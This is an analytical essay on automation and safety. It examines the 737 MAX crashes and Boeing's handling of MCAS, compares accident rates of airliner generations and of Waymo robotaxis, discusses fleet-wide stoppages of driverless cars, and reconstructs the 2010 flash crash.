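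The captain then moved two switches that cut the electric power to the stabiliser. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told them what to do. The crew also knew about the new sensor. FlightGlobal reports that the Indonesian investigators thought this "may have helped", though they called the captain's decision to carry on to Jakarta "highly unusual".

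After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

That crew took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, the first officer called out four seconds after take-off that the airspeed readings disagreed. The left side recorded 164 knots and the right 173. The pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude, and later for their speed.

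MCAS activated after the pilots retracted the flaps, and again about five seconds after they trimmed against it. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew trimmed against it each time, but not by enough the last few times. The House Committee reports that in Indonesian investigators' simulator tests, two MCAS activations without any response from the pilot made the column too heavy to move. In the last seconds of the flight, the pilots were pulling with up to 100 pounds of force, according to Fortune (2018). The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

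Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the captain's display when the left sensor failed, ten seconds after the aircraft began to lift its nose. His airspeed reading dropped from 170 knots to 156, the minimum safe speed marker rose to 170, and the flight director bar moved to ten degrees below the horizon. The left sensor's reading soon reached 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's.

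After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain trimmed back only part of the way. He fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches, then used them as the procedure required. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, and the pilots still had to pull on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, so the switches were evidently no longer in the cutout position. Someone briefly trimmed up twice. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

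### One fault, many alarms

The aircraft's computers used the angle-of-attack reading for several purposes, so one bad sensor caused faults that seemed unrelated. It set off the stall warning, distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, and triggered MCAS. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. The pilots received airspeed and altitude alerts, which call for different checklists from the runaway stabiliser procedure that would have stopped MCAS.

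An alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing intended it to be standard, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft had no working alert. Boeing knew this by August 2017. It planned to fix the problem in 2020 and told neither the airlines nor, at first, the regulator.

MCAS was also easy to mistake for something else. A runaway stabiliser typically keeps moving, while MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused whenever the pilot trimmed. The 737 already had a speed trim system that moved the stabiliser on its own, though more slowly. The Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of speed trim (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, quoted by the House Committee). MCAS was an extreme automation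 surprise because studying the manual could not have prepared the crew for it.

### The assumption of four seconds

A manufacturer has to rate how dangerous each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The House Committee found that this rating did not require a second sensor. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting in time. The NTSB describes the assumed reaction as "immediate", and the House Committee puts the assumed reaction time at four seconds.

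Boeing had reason to doubt this from the start. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots, working with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had gained too much speed. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company found no record of sending any of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee they had not known of the result.

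The NTSB found that the tests had also been too easy. To simulate a failure, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not reproduce the sensor fault. The test pilots therefore had no stick shaker or conflicting instrument readings to distract them. The crews of the two accident flights and of the earlier Lion Air flight, whose crew survived, did have those distractions, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

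The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It compared the alerts with the failure messages on Air France 447. It wanted the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could produce, and to develop displays that show pilots which action to take first. Boeing's assumption was consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so the weakness could exist in other aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, looked for studies supporting the guidance on reaction times and found none.

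### Why MCAS was not in the manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a short course, without simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". The employees at the meeting decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers had approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The House Committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

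Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described the system by name, and as new, to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines. A 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines offers some support for this, as it had two slides on MCAS, but they described the weaker version. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, not the details of its systems. The committee thought it hard to know whether the omission was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

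For the pilots, this was opacity through secrecy, to use Burrell's term, whatever Boeing's intentions were. The logic of MCAS was simple enough that Boeing could have explained it to any airline pilot in a paragraph.

This favours the view that the MAX is a case of ordinary concealment and poor engineering, and tells us little about automation in general. Other details also support this view. The MAX is a poor example of step 3, because Boeing's engineers had foreseen the sensor failure. The crashes do not fit easily into Perrow's category of system accidents, because a single failed part was enough to start the sequence and the tanker already had the remedy. There is also little sign of the skill loss in step 2. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand, and both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Indonesian report, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents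 Archives, criticises the Lion Air crew's manual handling and teamwork, but adds that the same weaknesses had appeared in their training.

The general argument is stronger when applied beyond the cockpit. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing's wish to avoid training costs can hardly explain why its own chief engineer didn't know this. The FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, and the Joint Authorities panel found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. Each person could have understood the program, but hardly anyone had all the facts about it. This kind of opacity grows with the size and complexity of a system, even if nobody keeps secrets.

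Boeing had also made the pilots the safeguard against a sensor failure, much as the designer Bainbridge describes would have done, but it withheld the information they needed to do the job. The general argument predicts Boeing's reliance on the pilots but does not cover its decision to withhold that information.

### The second crash and the pilots

Secrecy about MCAS explains the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued a directive instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Neither document mentioned MCAS, but Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, and their aircraft still crashed.

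Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, as Flightradar24 notes. The American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments, and the NTSB (2023) complained of "insufficient attention to the human performance aspects of the accident". Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had contributed even more than the design. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, told AviationPros that the investigation should have explored more fully why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

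Lauber's complaint is a fair criticism of the inquiry but a weak defense of the design. Two of the three crews lost control, and the crew that kept control had an extra pilot and a useful clue. The crashes support step 4 only in showing that these pilots were slower and less consistent than the designers had assumed. They do not show that automation had made these pilots worse than earlier pilots would have been.

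### Redesign and return to service

Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. It also limited MCAS so that pilots can always override it by pulling on the column. These are largely the safeguards the tanker already had. Boeing promised new manuals and training as well.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months, and required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. No MAX had a fatal crash in the four years that followed. The two earlier fatal crashes came within 22 months of the aircraft's entry into service, when far fewer were flying, so the later record is fairly good evidence that the changes dealt with the MCAS problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place.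 Nobody died, and automation played no part.

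## Accident rates of automated airliners and driverless cars

Air France 447 and the two 737 MAX crashes show how automation can contribute to an accident, but crash reports leave out the accidents that automation prevents. Accident rates for whole fleets reflect both effects, so they can show whether automated vehicles end up more dangerous, though not which of the five steps is true.

### Two generations of jets

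Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, published in February 2026, sorts airliners into four generations. The first two had dials and simpler autopilots, and few of them still fly. Generation 3 dates from 1980 and added electronic displays and a flight management computer. Generation 4 began in 1988 with the Airbus A320. These jets have fly-by-wire controls that limit what the pilot can command, such as the stall protection that Air France 447 lost along with its speed readings.

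In the ten years to the end of 2025, generation 3 jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and generation 4 jets had 0.04. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if anyone dies or is seriously injured. Airlines made about 35 million jet flights in 2025. At these rates, generation 3 jets would be expected to have 4.9 fatal accidents over that many flights, and generation 4 jets 1.4. Excluding accidents that hurt only people on the ground, the rates are 0.13 and 0.02, and the expected numbers are 4.6 and 0.7.

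The gap is widest for loss of control in flight, the category that includes stalls. The limits on pilots' commands exist to prevent this type of accident. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. That figure seems to cover each generation's whole history, because in the last ten years generation 4 had none, while generation 3 had 0.06 per million flights.

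An earlier improvement came from giving pilots more information. Fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or water were 87 per cent rarer in generation 3 than in generation 2. Airbus attributes this drop to navigation displays, flight management computers and a system that warns of terrain ahead. These devices made the aircraft's position easier to follow, which is the opposite of what step 1 predicts.

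Comparing the two newer generations of airliners shows what happened when manufacturers added another layer of automation, which can overrule the pilot. Fatal accidents became less common, whereas they should have become more common or much worse if the general argument were right about the total effect. Both generations are highly automated, so the comparison does not show how safe airliners would be if pilots flew them by hand.

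### How far to trust the aircraft figures

Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Fatal airliner crashes are hard to hide, so any bias is more likely to come from the choice of groups, periods and exclusions than from miscounted crashes.

Those choices matter because the rates depend on very few accidents. In 2025, generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights and generation 3 jets about 14 million. If each generation averaged 15 million flights a year over the decade, the rate of 0.04 represents six fatal accidents and the rate of 0.14 represents 21. If the two generations were equally safe, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but one more accident would raise the generation 4 rate by a sixth.

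Air France 447 crashed in 2009, so the ten-year rate no longer includes it, though the longer record behind the 91 per cent still should. Airbus also leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified. In June 2025 a Boeing 787, a generation 4 jet, lost engine thrust and crashed shortly after take-off, killing 260 people. The figures omit this crash because its cause was still under investigation when Airbus published them.

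The 737 MAX is in generation 3 in this scheme because it is an update of an older design without full fly-by-wire protection. That is consistent with Airbus's definitions, but it means the two crashes in which MCAS pushed the nose down count against the less automated generation. If both crashes are moved to generation 4 and the 787 is added, generation 4 has nine accidents and generation 3 has 19. The rates are then about 0.06 and 0.13 per million flights, on the same assumption of 15 million flights a year, so generation 4 still has less than half the rate of generation 3.

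Another weakness of the loss-of-control figure is that Airbus's category excludes accidents caused primarily by the failure of a system or component. A crash that begins with a broken sensor, as the MAX crashes did, may therefore be counted in a different category. The 91 per cent figure shows how well the limits stop pilots from losing control of a working aircraft, but it may leave out accidents in which the automation itself went wrong.

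Newer jets also tend to fly for different airlines, on different routes and with differently trained crews, and Airbus does not adjust for these differences. All three fatal accidents it counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. A regional jet collided with a military helicopter, a cargo 747 ran off a runway, and a cargo MD-11 crashed on take-off. Fly-by-wire is unlikely to have prevented the collision. Airbus attributes part of the long decline in accidents to regulation, training and safety culture.

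Fatal accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway are 60 per cent rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3, while loss-of-control accidents are 91 per cent rarer. If better airlines and crews explained the whole decline in loss of control, other types of accident should have declined about as much. So the limits probably do prevent accidents, although the figures cannot show how many. Comparing the two generations within the same airlines, on similar routes, would be a better test.

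Airbus also reports 0.44 hull losses per million flights for generation 3 and 0.10 for generation 4. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or too damaged to be worth repairing. Comparing these rates is less useful, because an airline may write off an old aircraft for damage it would repair on a new one.

### Waymo and human drivers

An airliner has pilots who can take over, but a Waymo car carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. In difficult situations, its software can contact a remote helper, who answers questions about the scene. Waymo's latest crash comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes crashes regardless of fault.

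| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three.

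The human rates come from police reports in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. It does not correct the rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

Waymo acknowledges several limits to its figures. Its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths alone reliably. The figures exclude freeways and are not adjusted for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. Human drivers also use older cars on average, but this explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per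 cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

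Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. The institute could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The results therefore apply to one company's cars on certain streets and are weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

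It also provides little evidence about lost skill, since these cars have no driver whose skill could fade. Partly automated cars, which steer and brake but need a person to watch the road, are closer to the arrangement Bainbridge criticised. The institute warns that supervising them is so monotonous that people's attention flags, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Waymo avoids the problem inside the car by removing the driver, but still depends on people elsewhere.

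### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended its service. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve a car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

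Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a concentrated spike in requests had created a backlog. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had performed well at first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that more cars sent requests as the evening went on, increasingly overloading the helpers.

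A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. In an invented example, 20 helpers each need one minute per request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and must wait 30 minutes. The delay occurs because there are too few helpers, even though they are as skilled and attentive as before.

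This was a common-mode failure, because every car had the same cautious rule and met the same unusual condition on the same evening. Safety calculations that assume vehicles fail independently do not account for this kind of event. If each of 1,000 cars stalls on one day in a thousand, and the stalls are independent, one car stalls per day on average, and ten or more stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If a shared cause makes all 1,000 stall together on one day in a thousand, the average is still one stall per day, but the whole fleet stops about once every three years.

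The trouble also spread from car to car, through the road and the people the cars all relied on rather than directly through their software. Each waiting car lengthened the queue for the others, and a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Helpers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car separately.

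The overload also affected the city's emergency staff. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The system was opaque to firefighters facing an empty car in the road, because they had no driver to ask and could not reach anyone who knew what the car would do next.

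Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the individual car. A lift can stop safely because it blocks only its own shaft, and a single car that stops as a precaution is usually a minor nuisance, but 1,500 cars stopping together obstruct the city. Whoever decided how many helpers to employ and what the cars should do if none was free had to foresee that difference.

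Jain said Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a large power cut, so that cars need not consult a helper at traffic lights that are out (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but a mistaken instruction would also reach every car and could cause another common-mode failure.

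On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and crews had to tow several that ran out of charge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also describes a car that drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, one for two hours, and it is unclear how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. The case is weaker evidence than the power cut, but it again shows many cars running into the same difficulty together.

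The floods of 18 November 2026 caused a smaller stoppage. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it suspended the Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) names two places where cars were stuck. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one of the cars had stopped in front of water spouting from the road and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo agreed to pause the service ahead of the next storm, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). Stopping early kept the cars out of the way but withdrew a whole taxi service at once.

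The clearest sign of a shared fault that month came from freeways, which Waymo's crash comparison leaves out, when three of its cars drove into the same active construction closure on Highway 101. The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets as well. Three human drivers might have made the same mistake for separate reasons, and correcting one would not have corrected the others, whereas a software error or its correction can affect every Waymo car.

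### Average risk and extreme risk

Automation can lower the average risk by making each vehicle fail less often, yet make the worst events larger because many vehicles can fail together. Waymo's record so far fits this description if the size of an event is measured by the number of cars involved. For injuries, there is strong evidence that the average risk is lower but very little evidence that the worst events are larger.

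A rare failure would have to be severe to cancel this benefit. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A fleet-wide failure would cancel that gain if it caused 841 injury crashes, equivalent to one for more than half of the cars that stalled in San Francisco. The December power cut came nowhere near that number. A faulty software update that disabled the brakes of a much larger fleet conceivably could reach it, and hospitals would then receive hundreds of injured people on the same day.

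The number of miles driven is weak evidence of how likely such an event is. Each mile is another chance for an ordinary crash, so 271 million miles is a large sample for estimating ordinary crash rates. But a fault that affects every car at once makes the whole fleet a single case, so the relevant measure is how long the fleet has operated. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Six years without a disaster of this kind would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such disasters happen less than about once every two years on average. Even this overstates the evidence, since the fleet was small for much of that time and the software has kept changing.

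Aircraft have shared faults too, but regulators had more than four months between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which they could have grounded the fleet. When a fleet of driverless cars receives the same instruction in the same minute, there may be no such interval, and a shared fault would become a catastrophe because the cars would fail at nearly the same time.

The published accident rates for aircraft count every fatal accident equally, so they cannot show whether rare accidents are becoming larger. The three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 killed 83 people in total, while the unclassified 787 crash killed 260. Reporting deaths per million flights alongside accidents per million would show whether fewer accidents also meant fewer deaths. Records of how often automation hands control back to pilots, and how often they cope, would show whether crews are getting worse at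 taking over, which a falling accident rate can conceal.

For driverless cars, the gap in the data is wider. Waymo's crash comparison includes only crashes in which its own vehicle made contact, so it does not count patients in delayed ambulances. In January 2026 the company told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but it did not disclose how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later shared some data on the stoppages. San Francisco told the regulator that the city's own records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency response.

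A proper test would record every stoppage by every company, with the number of cars, how long they stood still, the software version and any emergency vehicle they delayed. It would calculate rates per mile driven and per hour of service, and compare the stoppages with the behaviour of human-driven taxis in the same power cut or storm. People also block junctions when traffic lights fail, and in December the police had to direct traffic by hand. If driverless fleets have fewer stoppages per mile but a larger share of them in a few very big events, automation has made the rare failures larger, unless human drivers cause just as much obstruction on such days.

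## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next quarter of an hour. No economic news explained either movement. Nobody could send one instruction to all the programs trading American shares that afternoon, the way Waymo could to every car it had on the road.

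### Order books and fast traders

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists people's offers to buy or sell, with the price and amount of each. A trade happens when somebody accepts one of these offers. The spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, and anyone in a hurry to trade has to pay it. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much, which requires plenty of orders near the current price.

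High-frequency trading firms use programs that place, cancel and accept orders within thousandths of a second. They buy and sell all day but rarely hold much for long, and they supply many of the orders waiting to be filled. In the market where the crash seems to have started, no rule required them or anyone else to keep offering to buy.

That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in their price without selling the shares. One contract was worth about $55,000.

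### From the first sale to the recovery

The American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), needed almost five months to publish their full findings on the crash, in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Before it, prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce.

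At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Press reports and later research identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

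High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs were among the first buyers. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

At about 2:41 the fast traders began to sell what they had bought, and the price fell more steeply. Their programs then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades all counted as volume, and the automatic sale sped up as volume rose.

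By 2:45:28, buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The automatic selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell. A safeguard at the CME then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied soon after trading resumed, and then rose.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. They could not tell whether the data were faulty or something terrible had happened that they had not heard about. Some carried on, and others offered worse prices or withdrew. With so few real buyers left, customers' automatic sell orders were matched with offers to buy at absurdly low prices, which dealers had placed only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Accenture's shares traded at $39.98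 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

The staff who had to decide whether to resume trading were the people in the market most like Bainbridge's operators, because an automatic system had stopped and left them with a decision they lacked the information to make. But there is no sign that they had lost any skill, and withdrawing was prudent for each firm, though harmful when many did it at once. Step 5 fits the crash much better, because the fall spread from futures to shares within minutes. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reasonably compares modern markets to a nuclear plant, Perrow's standard case of tight coupling.

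### How a sale rule tied to volume feeds on itself

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) pointed out a feedback loop in the regulators' account. The first sales raised trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The danger of such a loop depends on how often the contracts change hands.

In a hypothetical order book, buyers want 1,000 contracts at a price of 100, 1,000 more at 99, 1,000 more at 98, and so on down. No new buyers arrive. Other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves without moving the price. A program then starts selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. In one version, each contract it sells goes straight to a buyer who keeps it. In the other, fast traders pass each contract around, and it changes hands 20 times before reaching such a buyer.

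| Minute | Contracts sold, one change of hands | Price at the end | Contracts sold, 20 changes of hands | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 2 | 981 | 99 | 2,520 | 97 |
| 3 | 988 | 98 | 5,436 | 92 |
| 4 | 989 | 97 | 10,685 | 81 |

If each contract changes hands only once, the program's own trades add little to the volume, and its sales level off at 989 a minute. If each changes hands 20 times, the 900 contracts sold in the first minute add 18,000 to the volume, and 9 per cent of that is another 1,620 contracts to sell. If each changes hands *n* times, every contract sold leads to 0.09 × *n* more sales in the next minute. Sales level off if that number is below one, so *n* must be below about 11, and otherwise they keep growing. An instruction not to sell below 97 would have stopped the runaway sale early in the third minute.

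The real sale grew less sharply, averaging about 2,700 contracts a minute up to the pause, and new buyers arrived. Anyone at the company could have understood the rule, but nobody there could see how much of the volume came from programs trading the same contracts with one another.

### What 16 fast accounts did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that outside researchers almost never see, which identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They sorted the accounts by behaviour, using the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, which buy and sell all day and keep their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of the volume in those three days.

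In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted to buy. On any of the four days, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups together could not have absorbed the surplus even if they had all stayed in the market. Most of it went to other traders, many of whom were probably selling shares at the same time.

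The team then found that the link between price changes and the high-frequency traders' buying and selling did not change while prices were falling, although it did for the market makers. High-frequency traders had also tended to act just ahead of price moves on the three ordinary days. On those days, they made 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer to sell, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before the price rose.

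In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The final version, published in 2017, is more cautious and reports only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. Both findings can be true, because a pattern that does little harm in a deep market can push the price down quickly in a thin one. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. The evidence is strong that they did not start the fall. They probably amplified it, but the study cannot measure by how much, because prices and trades affect each other within the same second.

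### Disputes that the full records did not settle

Traders were sceptical of the regulators' explanation from the start. Selling at 9 per cent of volume meant, by design, that others did most of the trading. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes one market participant who denied that Waddell & Reed's decision caused the crash, and reports complaints that the regulators had never identified the seller of another 3,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the regulators had acknowledged in their preliminary report in May that the fall in futures might be a result of the turmoil. Basic facts were also disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller only placed offers and waited for buyers, but a later study with access to Waddell & Reed's orders found that half were to sell immediately.

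In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) identified another possible contributor to the crash when it charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders to keep them at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where they were visible but unlikely to trade.

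Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and modified its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book. Sarao later pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them find other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

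His guilty plea proves that he broke the law, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, but this does not prove that he caused the crash. He cancelled his orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed to it only by driving buyers away earlier. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used 34 days of trading data to test whether large sell orders as far from the best price as his push the price down. They found almost no effect, though the government's experts had found a significant one, and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compares him to someone who loots shops during a blackout.

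Aldrich and colleagues used a simulation to support the regulators' explanation. Ordinary traders in the simulation buy, sell and place orders at random, while fast traders sell whenever the price has dropped by two steps and then trade the contract among themselves. When ordinary traders accounted for 80 per cent of the activity, none of 100 runs ended in a crash. At 50 per cent, 53 runs did, and adding selling pressure like Waddell & Reed's raised the number to 68. The researchers built the fast traders to profit from rapid falls, so the model shows that such a crash is possible without any news, but not that this one happened that way.

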